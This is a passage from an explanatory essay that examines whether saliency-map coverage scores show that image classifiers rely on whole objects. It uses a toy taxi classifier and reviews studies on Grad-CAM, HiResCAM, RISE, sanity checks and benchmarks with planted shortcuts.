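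Moayeri and colleagues applied the same approach to a well-known collection of celebrity photos, which researchers had used to study classifiers that rely on gender to label hair colour. They found hidden units that responded to faces instead of hair, and the images that activated one of these units most strongly seemed to show people of the same race. They concluded that a classifier may associate brown skin with brown hair. Race was therefore a latent cue in the data until they noticed it, but the unit that responded to it was still a hidden representation after they had described it.

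A hidden unit can also respond to something familiar, such as wheels. An unnoticed cue may affect the score through many units, so inspecting them one by one might never reveal it. Suppose that all the taxis in the taxi city are one car model, with an unusual radiator grille that no private car has. The grille would be a latent feature in the data and a partial feature of the object. Nobody will test whether the classifier uses the grille unless they think of it.

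### Reliance means that an intervention changes the output

To say that a classifier relies on a feature is to say that changing the feature would change its output. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) expresses this as a difference between two averages:

effect of C = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

Here f is the classifier's output, E is the average over images, and C is a feature that is either present (1) or absent (0). The "do" means that someone sets C by intervention and leaves everything that does not depend on C unchanged, instead of selecting images in which C already has that value.

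Suppose the paint account of the taxi classifier is true, and a researcher compares the average score of photos with a roof sign to that of photos without one. The cars with signs are yellow taxis and score 1, while the cars without signs are mostly grey and score about 0, so the comparison gives the sign an effect of nearly 1. But the sign's true effect is 0, because if the researcher removes it from a taxi, the car is still yellow and the score stays at 1.

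*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) makes the same criticism of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept found in a network's hidden layers is associated with a prediction. If colour is correlated with cats in the data, TCAV can link the concept "cat" to the output of a classifier that uses only colour.

An average can also hide differences between photos. If removing the sign lowers the average score by 0.3, every photo's score may have fallen by 0.3, or 30% of the scores may have fallen from 1 to 0 while the rest stayed the same. *CEBaB* (2022), which concerns text classifiers, therefore distinguishes the average effect from the effect on a single input. For one photo, the effect is the expected score after the edit minus the score before it, with everything else in the scene held fixed.

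Holding everything else fixed is difficult, and the causal concept effect depends on how the researcher produces the changed image. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect* proposes using a trained image generator to produce it. *OCCAM* (2026) removes one concept at a time from an image and interprets the change in the prediction as that concept's causal influence. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works without access to the classifier's internals.

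Removal tests whether a feature is necessary for the score, but it gives the wrong impression of an any-part classifier. Without the roof sign, the lettering still gives a score of 1, and vice versa. The score falls to 0 only when the sign, lettering and licence plate are all gone. Showing the feature without the rest of the object, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with the empty feeders, tests whether it is sufficient. Both the one-part and any-part classifiers would give a score of 1 to a plain white van with a roof sign.

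The table below gives the six formulas' scores after four edits to a photo that originally scored 1. The new background is a field. "Parts rearranged" means cutting up the car and moving the pieces around, while keeping the sign, lettering and plate visible and the amount of yellow unchanged.

| Account | Background swapped | Taxi painted blue | Sign removed | Parts rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
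| Whole object | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| One part (the sign) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any of several parts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow paint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Street | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |

Changing the background lowers the score only under the street and mixture accounts, so a classifier whose score holds steady may still be relying on the sign or the paint. Of the four edits, only rearranging the parts sharply lowers the whole-object classifier's score. The any-part classifier passes all four tests, but so would a classifier that relied on the unnoticed radiator grille. Unchanged scores therefore rule out some accounts without establishing any particular one.

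The researcher also has to look at the scores, because the label can stay the same when the scores change. If no other label scores above 0.4, the mixture classifier outputs "taxi" after all four edits, even though three of them lowered the score for "taxi".

People have run tests like the blue-paint one on real networks. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), recolouring three autumn maples green changed a ResNet-50's prediction to "oak" for two of them and "willow" for the third. Three photos are very few, but *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a larger test in which swapping the colour channels changed almost all of the correct predictions for some ImageNet classes.

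Cutting up a taxi to rearrange its parts also creates edges that no real taxi has, and the score may fall because of those edges rather than the new arrangement. One check is to cut the taxi along the same lines and put the pieces back where they were. Moayeri and colleagues object similarly to tests that cover regions with noise, because the resulting pictures are unlike anything in the training data.

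### Whether the whole object is the right standard

It would be odd to require a classifier to rely on the whole object if people don't do so themselves. Boggust and colleagues' examples of the dog's face and the hockey rink suggest that people often don't. A person who sees a taxi's roof sign above a line of parked vans will say "taxi" without seeing a wheel.

A strict whole-object classifier would be worse at this under the toy formula. If a bus hides all but the taxi's roof sign and windows, two of the five parts remain visible and the score is 0.4, while the any-part classifier still gives a 1. The whole-object formula also gives an ordinary private car a score of 0.8, because the car has every part except the sign. If "private car" is also a label, the classifier should give the sign far more weight than the wheels, rather than weighting all parts equally, because only the sign distinguishes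 a taxi from a private car.

Using the background is not always a fault either. Geirhos and colleagues note that people recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but that missing context affects people's answers much less than a network's. That suggests a weaker standard, under which a classifier may use the street as a clue but should still recognise a taxi in a field. The mixture classifier would meet this standard, with a score of 0.8, and the street classifier would not.

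Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist the saliency maps of a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign. For some correct predictions, the salient region included skin around the lesion. The dermatologist found these cases interesting, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the pigmented area and the classifier might be responding to changes that doctors miss. In other cases, the classifier relied on artefacts that appeared only in the benign photos, and the dermatologist said they would discard the classifier. Both cues were outside the lesion, so the dermatologist could not have judged from location alone which one was a problem.

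Bell and Wang object to human-likeness as a general standard. Nobody has a complete account of how people see, some findings about visual perception differ between societies, and in fields such as medical diagnosis the aim is often to do better than people. They also question requiring a classifier to work on new data without specifying which data. Every correlation fails in some imaginable setting, so anyone testing reliability has to specify which settings matter.

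A classifier can therefore be good enough for a given job without relying on the whole object. A city that wants to count its own yellow taxis can use the paint classifier as long as the taxis stay yellow and few private cars are yellow. A city with black taxis that have the same roof sign could use the one-part classifier, even though it ignores almost all of the car.

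## The argument from coverage and the evidence for it

To test a classifier with edited photos, someone has to think of each edit, make it and check the result. A program can compute a coverage score for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from ordinary photos. Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, proposed using the in-object share to find classes for which a classifier had learned a correlation that fails outside the training photos, such as the one between camels and deserts, without a person having to look through every class. The higher the share, they write, "the more certain we can be that the network has learned the actual object", as opposed to the background.

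Szandała and Maciejewski made the saliency maps with Grad-CAM. They used Detectron2, an object detection program from Facebook's AI research group, to draw a box around each object it found, and ignored the names it gave to the objects. If a photo had several boxes, they calculated the share for each and kept the highest, so a photo of a camel and its rider could get a high share even if most of the saliency was on the rider.

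### Results for nine classes and for a thousand

Szandała and Maciejewski began by repeating the wolf experiment with 40 photos of each animal, making sure that not all the wolves stood in snow. This time the maps highlighted a different background cue, bare trees and bushes, because most of the wolf photos came from the wild.

The researchers then retrained a ResNet-50 to sort photos into nine broad classes, with about 500 photos per class. The averages leave out photos in which the detector found no object.

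| Class | In-object share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 85% | 96% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 84% | 94% |
| Bird | 78% | 88% |
| Camel | 74% | 23% |
| Ship | 68% | 88% |
| Fish | 68% | 63% |
| Insect | 66% | 77% |
| Musical instrument | 59% | 82% |
| Snowboard | 28% | 82% |

Snowboards had by far the lowest share, and Szandała and Maciejewski saw in the maps that the saliency was on the sky. Accuracy did not reveal this, since it was equally high for snowboards and musical instruments. The snowboard result is their best evidence for the method, although they did not replace the sky to test whether the "snowboard" score would fall.

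They considered the other eight classes satisfactory, including camels, which had a share of 74%. But the network recognised only 23% of the camels, about twice what guessing among nine classes would achieve, so the high share did not mean that it had learned to recognise camels. The share may be high because they seem to have made each map for the class with the highest score. If the network mistook a camel for a dog, the map would be for "dog" but could still lie on the camel.

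Szandała and Maciejewski also don't report what share boxes of this size would contain by chance, so all of the shares are hard to judge. If the boxes in the snowboard photos filled 7% of the frame, even a share of 28% would be four times the chance level.

For a larger test, they ran VGG-11, a network that others had trained on ImageNet, on about 50 photos of each of the 1,000 classes. The share was 97% for Japanese spaniels and 93% for Persian cats, but 8% for valleys, 2% for seashores and close to zero for mosques. Many of the low scores were false alarms. A detector can't draw a box around a valley as it can around an object, and in one valley photo it had boxed a person while the network correctly used the surroundings. The detector also could not recognize some of the objects, such as bell cotes (small shelters for church bells).

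One low score did lead to a discovery. The black-and-gold garden spider had a share of 11%, although the detector boxed the spider well, because most of the saliency was on the web. Szandała and Maciejewski then pasted a deer's head onto a photo of a web. VGG-11 had labelled the original web photo "web" and the deer photo "hartebeest", but it labelled the combined image "black-and-gold garden spider".

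This is stronger evidence than the 11% because it comes from an intervention. It shows that VGG-11 can produce the label for a web with something in front of it, even when there is no spider. However, this is a single picture, and the web alone did not produce the label. It also does not show whether VGG-11 would recognise the spider on a leaf.

Szandała and Maciejewski acknowledge that their method cannot detect when a network has learned something wrong about the object itself, such as associating "cab" with yellow.

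### The argument in four premises

Szandała and Maciejewski contrast the object with the background. It is a stronger claim that a classifier learned the whole object, and a high in-object share is not enough to support it, because the saliency could all be on a taxi's roof sign. The best case for the stronger claim starts with maps that fit the object closely, with both SC and GTC high and well above chance in a large number of photos. It then needs four premises:

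1. **The map is faithful.** The classifier's output depends on the salient pixels and not on the others.
2. **Location identifies the feature.** If the salient pixels lie on the object, the classifier is using the object, and not merely a colour, a texture or an unnoticed cue in the same place.
3. **Covering every part means using the parts together.** If every part is salient, the output depends on all the parts and on their arrangement.
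4. **The tested images represent what the classifier learned.** It uses the same features in photos that nobody has tested.

If all four are true, the classifier relies on the whole object.

Each premise has some support. Saliency methods calculate their maps from the classifier's own responses, so it is reasonable to expect the maps to reflect what the classifier uses. If the background does not affect the score, whatever does affect it must be on the object. There is no obvious reason why a classifier that relied only on the roof sign would respond to the wheels, so saliency on the wheels suggests that it uses them too. People also accept the premise about the tested images whenever they trust accuracy on held-out photos.

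The taxi example shows why the argument needs all four assumptions. If the map were unfaithful, it could outline the taxi while the score depended on the street. If location did not identify the feature, the classifier could be using only the taxi's paint. If covering the parts did not mean using them together, any one part might be enough for the classification. And if the tested photos were unrepresentative, the classifier could use the car in daylight and the glow of the shop windows at night.

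The weaker conclusion, that the classifier is not just using the background, does not depend on whether the parts work together or on whether the feature on the object is the paint or the whole car. The experiments with snowboards and spiders bear on this conclusion.

### Why a low score is more informative than a high one

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the taxi classifier relies on the street, and a 20% chance each that it relies on the whole car, the roof sign or the yellow paint. Suppose also that the in-object share comes out high 90% of the time if the classifier uses something on the car, and 10% of the time if it uses the street. Bayes' rule, which multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed score and rescales the results to add up to 100%, then gives:

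| The classifier relies on | Before the test | After a high share | After a low share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole car | 20% | 31% | 5% |
| The roof sign | 20% | 31% | 5% |
| The yellow paint | 20% | 31% | 5% |
| The street | 40% | 7% | 86% |

A high share nearly rules out the street account, but it cannot distinguish between the other three because a high share is expected under all of them. Even with an error-free test, a high share would raise the probability of the whole-car account to only 33%. A low share would strongly favour the street account. A high GTC would be evidence against the roof-sign account but not against the paint account.

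Finding one important feature outside the object is enough to show that a classifier may have a problem. Showing that it learned the whole object is harder, because that requires ruling out every other cue it could be using instead, including cues nobody has thought of.

Mistakes about low and high scores also have different consequences. After a false alarm, someone has spent time looking at some photos, and Szandała and Maciejewski had to check only the classes with the lowest shares. If someone wrongly trusts a classifier because of its high score, perhaps nobody will check it again until it fails in use.

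A low score does not prove a fault. The calculation assumes that the class is an object the detector can find, which was not true of valleys. The saliency method may also cause a low score, as Li and colleagues note. A low score is therefore a reason to run a further test, such as the one with the deer's head.

### Tests with a known shortcut

Researchers can plant a shortcut and check whether saliency reveals it. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding a watermark to a random corner of some zebra photos. They varied the proportion of zebra photos with a watermark and trained a separate network for each proportion. They then used a segmentation program to mark 12 kinds of region, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and ranked them by average saliency per pixel.

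Saliency off the animal revealed the network's reliance on the watermark earlier than accuracy did. The watermark stood out in the saliency maps once about 15% of the zebra training photos had one. Even at 25%, accuracy differed by only 3.6 percentage points between test photos with and without watermarks. The difference eventually reached 50 points, when the network was relying on the watermark alone.

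The zebra's eyes also ranked high, even in networks that used the watermark, because most of the training photos had no watermark and the networks learned real features alongside the shortcut. High saliency on the eyes therefore did not show that the shortcut was absent. A coverage score could easily miss a cue as small as the watermark. If a watermark fills 1% of the picture and each of its pixels is ten times as salient as each pixel outside it, it accounts for only about 9% of the total saliency, so the share inside the object could still be high.

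Hinns and Martens also used photos of people doing things in typical settings, such as climbing on rock walls and diving underwater. They trained one network on these photos and another on a mixture that included other settings. The network with the mixed training put more saliency on the person in all three activities they compared, and generally less on rock and water. This supports using saliency to compare two networks, and Hinns and Martens argue that an average saliency value means little without such a comparison. However, the person was the most salient region in only one of the six combinations of network and activity.

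### What experts did with the scores

Boggust and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to classify skin lesions. Its accuracy, averaged over malignant and benign lesions, was 82%. They compared LIME maps with outlines of the lesions and spent half an hour going through examples of each pattern with a dermatologist, who saw both high and low scores.

The dermatologist gained trust in the model from photos in which the map matched the lesion, and said that "obviously it does a pretty good job". A few photos with saliency elsewhere did not change this opinion. But after seeing many such photos, including the benign ones with artefacts, the dermatologist came to distrust even the predictions that had looked sound. Boggust and colleagues point out that a random selection of photos might not have revealed the problem or how common it was. Their session involved one dermatologist, and they do not report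 testing whether removing the artefacts changed the predictions.

The same issue arose in a second case study, which used text. A machine learning researcher examined a network that rated the appearance of beers from written reviews, in which annotators had marked the sentences about appearance. Most of the salient words were in those sentences, which the researcher found reassuring. But in some reviews with high SC, the single word "beautiful" was enough to produce the network's rating. The researcher did not think such a general word should be enough to separate appearance from the beer's other qualities, even though it was in a sentence about appearance.

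Boggust and colleagues also built a tool that lets a user paint a region on a photo and lists the classes whose saliency maps match it best. They tried it on a photo of an otterhound, using input gradients for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they painted the dog's face and body, the top three classes were all dog breeds, but none was otterhound. They write that the network may have learned features that dogs have in common, which is a cautious form of the argument from coverage.

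Boggust and colleagues then painted only the dog's head, and after that only the snout. The top classes were still dog breeds, so they concluded that the network associates even small features, such as black noses, with dogs. These results are therefore consistent with both a network that uses the whole dog and one that needs only the snout. Telling the two apart would require changing the photo, for example by hiding the snout, but the tool only compares maps of the original. When they painted a person's hand in the same photo, the matches included "cleaver" and "space bar", and they suggest checking whether the network relies too much on hands to recognise those objects.

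### How people read saliency maps

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a classifier will do. For each of 14 photos, 64 participants with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect the cat or horse in it, after seeing 12 similar photos with the network's results. The half who also saw saliency maps for those 12 photos were correct 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others.

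The maps had a larger effect on what people thought the network was using. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features named were ones that a map can highlight on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without maps, the figure was 55%, and people mentioned colour and background more often. Across both groups, participants expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of the photos. Alqaraawi and colleagues had avoided photos with very high or very low scores, so the predictions were harder than usual. Still, the maps led people to think that the animal's parts mattered but did little to help them predict the network's answers.

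People are also more forgiving of saliency maps that spill into the background than of maps that miss part of the object. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 participants Grad-CAM maps and asked which ones captured the object. Each map appeared in nine versions, with different cut-offs or colour ranges. On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine versions if the map covered the object and spilled into the background, but only 2.4 if it covered just part of the object. Boggust and colleagues flag maps with high GTC and low SC for possible reliance on context, so people may be most lenient with the maps whose backgrounds most need checking. Zhao and colleagues asked participants only whether the maps fit the object, not what they thought the network had learned.

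In the wolf experiment, the maps made students trust a bad classifier less, but saliency maps do not reliably improve people's judgement. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared people who saw maps with people who saw no explanation. Maps improved performance in 55% of those 47, made it worse in 30% and had no effect in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could find different effects under different conditions. Müller also notes that maps often increased people's trust without improving their results, and that a map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not what it does with the information there.

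### Recent uses of the argument

Researchers still treat coverage as a sign of quality. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) presents a method for merging several kinds of saliency map. It counts the merged map's coverage of a whole black grouse as an advantage over other maps, which highlight only the top or bottom of the bird. But the maps all come from the same classifier, and if that classifier uses only the top of the bird, the merged map is less accurate than one that highlights only the top.

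Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, make coverage a goal of training. They add a term to the usual loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ(β − α)

Here α is the average Grad-CAM saliency inside the object mask, β is the average outside it, and λ is the weight of the term. Training therefore rewards saliency on the object and penalises it elsewhere. Hundal and colleagues expect this to make the network rely on the object instead of "spurious regions".

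They tested six network designs on breast ultrasound images and photos of pets and flowers. For comparison, they trained the same designs to match regions chosen by CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, though these regions fitted the objects poorly. On the pets, one design, Swin, reached an IoU of 73% when trained with object masks and 5% with CLIP's regions, yet its accuracy was 90.6% with the masks and 91.5% with CLIP's regions. Across the 18 combinations of design and dataset, the masks gave higher accuracy than CLIP's regions in only half, and higher accuracy than ordinary training in 16, though often by little.

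Accuracy barely changed despite an enormous difference in coverage, so the accuracy figures provide little support for the idea that higher coverage reflects better learning. Hundal and colleagues describe the main benefit as better saliency maps, with more modest gains in accuracy. Similar accuracy does not show that the two kinds of network learned the same thing, because the test photos came from the same datasets as the training photos, and a shortcut would work equally well on both.

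*A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) uses Grad-CAM more carefully. It includes a map of one correctly classified leaf as an illustration and does not use it to measure where the disease is or how good the network is.

Hundal and colleagues also accept that saliency on the object does not guarantee that the output depends on the object, so they tested this by blacking out pixels, starting with the most salient. The networks trained with object masks lost confidence faster than those trained with CLIP's regions, as they should if the maps are faithful. But good coverage and good results on this kind of test do not always go together. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026), Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had the highest average IoU of the methods compared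 on both pets and birds. But on the removal test with birds, where lower is better, it scored 0.426, about 2.6 times the score of the paper's own method.

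## Whether a saliency map shows the pixels the classifier uses

Score-CAM's results on the birds suggest that a map can fit the object well without being faithful. Faithfulness is the first premise of the argument from coverage, but some failures of faithfulness don't weaken the argument. If a fault scatters saliency over the photo at random, SC falls, and a researcher becomes too suspicious of a sound classifier. The faults that matter here raise coverage, either by moving saliency onto the object when the classifier uses something else or by spreading it over the whole object when the classifier uses only a part.

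### Coarse grids and averaged gradients

Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid to the size of the photo, which spreads saliency beyond the cells it came from. Suppose the taxi classifier responds only to the roof sign, and only one cell of the 14 by 14 grid has any saliency. Bilinear interpolation spreads that cell's saliency outwards, fading to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells. About 1,000 pixels therefore get some saliency, four times as many as in the cell's own 16 by 16 block. About 690 of them count as salient if the cut-off is a tenth of the maximum, and about 160 if it is half.

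Some of the extra area falls on the car's roof, which raises GTC, and some on the street behind it, which lowers SC. If the cue were a marking on the kerb instead, part of its saliency would land on the wheels. The spread is only about one cell wide, so it matters for small objects but hardly at all for a taxi that fills the photo. Each cell's response also depends on pixels outside its own block, because the filters in successive layers cover overlapping areas, and enlarging the grid hides this dependence.

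Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe a different fault, in the averaging step. Because each feature map gets a single averaged weight, Grad-CAM ignores cases in which the derivative is large at some positions and zero at others. Take a feature map with two positions and a response of 4 at both. Let the derivative be 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so that the second has no effect on the score. The average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM shows 2 at both. HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each response by its own derivative before adding the feature maps together:

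H(i, j) = Σₖ (∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)) · Aₖ(i, j)

In the example, this gives 4 and 0.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer turns the last feature maps into scores. There, the score is a constant plus one term for each feature map and position. Each term is a response times a fixed weight, which is also the derivative of the score with respect to that response. HiResCAM's value at a position, H(i, j), is therefore the sum of all the terms from that position, and the values of H add up to the score minus the constant. The proof covers positions in the last feature maps, so it doesn't show which pixels produced the responses there.

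Many networks are unaffected by the averaging fault. Standard ResNets and DenseNets average each feature map over all positions before the final layer. This makes the derivative the same at every position, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps. Szandała and Maciejewski's nine-class network was a ResNet-50, but for their test on 1,000 classes they used VGG-11, which ends in several fully connected layers. Neither method has been proven to show which pixels such networks use.

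Draelos and Carin measured the difference in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 trained on PASCAL VOC, both altered so that the final layer received the feature maps without averaging. With the best cut-off for each class and method, the average IoU in the ResNet-34 was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM, and in the DenseNet-121 it was 29.4% and 28.9%. Grad-CAM's less faithful maps thus fitted the objects slightly better. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps usually found Grad-CAM's bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

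The inflation is small on average and does not occur for every class. In the DenseNet-121, HiResCAM had a higher IoU than Grad-CAM for 9 of the 20 classes. The fault can also shift saliency away from the relevant region. In chest scans with lung abnormalities, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, even though HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

Draelos and Carin reject IoU as a test of whether a saliency method is correct, but they accept it as a test of the classifier once the method has been proven correct. They therefore interpret their own low scores as a sign that the two networks used the background to some extent. IoU alone can't establish this, because a map that covers only a dog's snout also has a low IoU.

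### Maps that redraw the picture

Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps are crisp and tend to trace the outlines of things in the photo. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They replaced a trained Inception network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layer that produces the scores back to the first, and recomputed the maps after each step.

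The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as random numbers replaced the network's learned weights. Guided Backpropagation's map stayed the same even when all the weights were random, as did the map from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. A coverage score based on Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM would be about the same for the trained network and for one with random weights.

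Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they correctly predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks could do this only by memorising each image's label, and they did no better than guessing on new images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive saliency to most of each digit. Its maps therefore covered the digits well even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

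Methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel values give such digits high coverage partly because of the multiplication itself. A black pixel has the value 0, so its saliency is 0 whatever the weights are. Every salient pixel therefore lies on the digit, and SC is 1.0 for any network, trained or untrained. The same holds for Integrated Gradients when its starting point is a black image. The effect is weaker on photographs, but Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in these maps after randomising several blocks of the network. The randomisation completely changed the signs of the saliency values but changed their sizes much less, so a researcher who computed coverage from absolute values would miss most of the change.

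Saliency maps tend to trace outlines, and the reason is easiest to see in a network with one layer of filters. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. Across a patch of even colour, the pattern of active positions is the same around every pixel, so the gradient stays constant until it reaches an edge. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which involves no training and no classifier, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Tracing outlines raises saliency coverage when the animal is in focus against a blurred background, because most of the edges are on the animal, but lowers it in a photo of a busy street, where edges are everywhere.

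*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. Its experiments used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and separate networks trained to name one or the other. Both the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of an untrained network. Guided Backpropagation can therefore carry information about a classifier. But most photos in coverage studies have one main object, and the method failed the original test on photos of that kind.

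Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong place. Grad-CAM, for example, passed but can highlight positions that don't affect the score. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and reports that HiT's maps changed greatly when the weights were random. The paper takes this as a sign that the network uses the salient regions, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

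### Random masks and the neighbours of a cue

RISE repeatedly hides random parts of a photo and credits each of the classifier's scores to all the parts left visible. An irrelevant area can therefore gain saliency because it was visible together with the real cue. Sakowicz (2022) calls this side effect "saliency misattribution" in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*.

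The RISE formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the score is 1 when the taxi's roof sign is visible and 0 otherwise, and each cell of the mask is visible with probability p. The sign then has an importance of 1. A distant pixel has an importance of p, the average score over all the masks. A pixel near the sign has more, because the two often fall in the same cell. If the pixel is half a cell to one side and the cells have sharp edges, this happens half of the time, and its importance is

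0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × p

which is 0.75 when p is 0.5. In Sakowicz's main experiment, p was 0.5 and the masks had 7 by 7 cells, so each cell was 32 pixels wide on a photo of 224 pixels. A sign 10 pixels high would have a halo several times its own size. RISE's soft edges change the exact figures.

Sakowicz's claim that misattribution diminishes as the number of masks grows holds for the uneven credit that arises by chance, but not for the halo, which comes from the size of the cells. The halo raises GTC when the classifier uses a small part of the object.

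In a demonstration, Sakowicz divided a photo into cells with a dog at the top, a cat at the bottom right and neither animal at the bottom left. As p rose to 0.9, the bottom left cell's saliency for "dog" approached that of the dog's cell. The cat's cell didn't show this effect, because showing the cat raised the probability of "cat" and so lowered that of "dog". Areas that suggest no label are the most prone to misattribution. These include plain background and also parts of the object that the classifier doesn't use, such as a blank car door.

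Random masks can lower coverage too. When Sakowicz moved a cell boundary so that it ran through the most salient goldfish in a photo, another goldfish became the most salient.

### Sharpening a map with earlier layers

Some researchers try to fix the coarseness of Grad-CAM by using the network's earlier layers, where the grids are finer. Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, enlarges the map to the size of the preceding stage of the network and multiplies it by the average response there:

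m(i, j) = (1/C) Σ꜀ x(i, j, c)

Here x(i, j, c) is the response of filter c at position (i, j), and C is the number of filters. The method first divides m by its maximum, so that its values lie between 0 and 1. It repeats these steps until the map is as large as the photo.

The average m is the same for every label. It shows where the photo activates many filters strongly, but not whether those responses raise or lower a label's score. Suppose a blurred Grad-CAM blob has equal saliency on a dog's coat and on the lawn beside it, and the average response on the lawn is half that on the coat. After four rounds of multiplication, the lawn has one sixteenth of the coat's saliency. SC rises sharply, but the calculation would be the same if the classifier were using the lawn.

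Szandała acknowledges that the method may highlight an object's shape "even if it extends beyond the original saliency region", and that it can't correct a map that highlights entirely the wrong place. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photos that VGG-16 classified with full confidence, removing the pixels ranked most salient by the sharpened maps hurt the network's predictions noticeably faster than removing those ranked most salient by plain Grad-CAM, which counts in the method's favour. The improvement over Excitation Backpropagation, another saliency method, was minor. Sharpening does not always enlarge coverage. On one photo of a wolf, Grad-CAM highlighted the body, whereas the sharpened map highlighted the area around the head.

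### Experiments in which the cue is known

All of this makes false coverage possible but does not show how often it occurs. To measure errors directly, researchers need classifiers whose cues they already know. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, made 64-by-64-pixel images with up to three white objects placed randomly on a black background. The objects were a letter (A or B), a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). The researchers chose a rule for the labels, trained a convolutional network on every allowed combination of objects, and confirmed that the network followed the rule by testing it on new images that differed in a single object.

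They tried two simple rules, in which the label depended on one object, and five complex rules. The table gives both simple rules and two of the complex ones.

| Kind of rule | The label is 1 if | A faithful map highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the large box is present | the large box |
| Simple | the letter is B | the letter |
| Complex | both boxes are present | both boxes |
| Complex | there is a large box and a small box, or no large box and the letter B | the letter if there is no large box, otherwise the boxes present |

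Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar counted a map as a success if more than half of its saliency lay on the correct objects. Under the simple rules, most of the ten leading methods averaged above half. The exceptions were the input gradient, a smoothed version of it, Guided Backpropagation and its predecessor DeConvNet. Only one method, a variant of DeepLIFT, succeeded on every combination that included both relevant and irrelevant objects. DeepLIFT compares the network's responses to an image with its responses to a reference image.

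Adding objects that the network did not use moved saliency away from the object it used. For example, when a network used only the large box, adding a letter moved part of the saliency from the box to the letter. If the letter is the object being classified and the box is a spurious cue, the saliency on the letter is false coverage.

Average performance fell for every method under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a related method named LRP barely reached the threshold, and Grad-CAM's performance fell further. Under the last rule in the table, every method failed on images with a large box, with or without a small one. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in the image under every rule, so nobody could have worked out the rule from its maps. A network that never used letters could therefore get a high score for coverage of the letter.

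The mark of one half is strict. The large box fills only 2.4% of the image, so a map with 40% of its saliency there does far better than chance but still fails. But these images are much simpler than photographs. When Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar put the same objects on photos of baseball stadiums, every method fell far short of the mark on its worst combination of objects, even under the simple rules.

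In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues used real photos of birds and avoided a weakness they had found in an earlier benchmark. Dogs and birds had different backgrounds in that benchmark, so a network could do well using only the animals or only the backgrounds, and it was unclear which a faithful map should highlight.

Zhou and colleagues took pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so a bird's appearance could not predict its label. They then took the photos with one of the two labels and altered a known region of each by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, and 70% of them scored above 95% on test photos. A network could score that high only by using the alteration, so nearly all of the saliency in a faithful map should fall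 inside the altered region.

None of the five methods consistently highlighted the pixels the classifier used. The best was SHAP, the family to which KernelSHAP belongs. On average, it put 69% of its saliency inside altered regions that filled 40% of the photo. As a network's accuracy improves during training, it must rely more on the alteration, so the share of saliency in the altered region should also grow. This trend was clear only for SHAP with watermarks, and was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and alteration.

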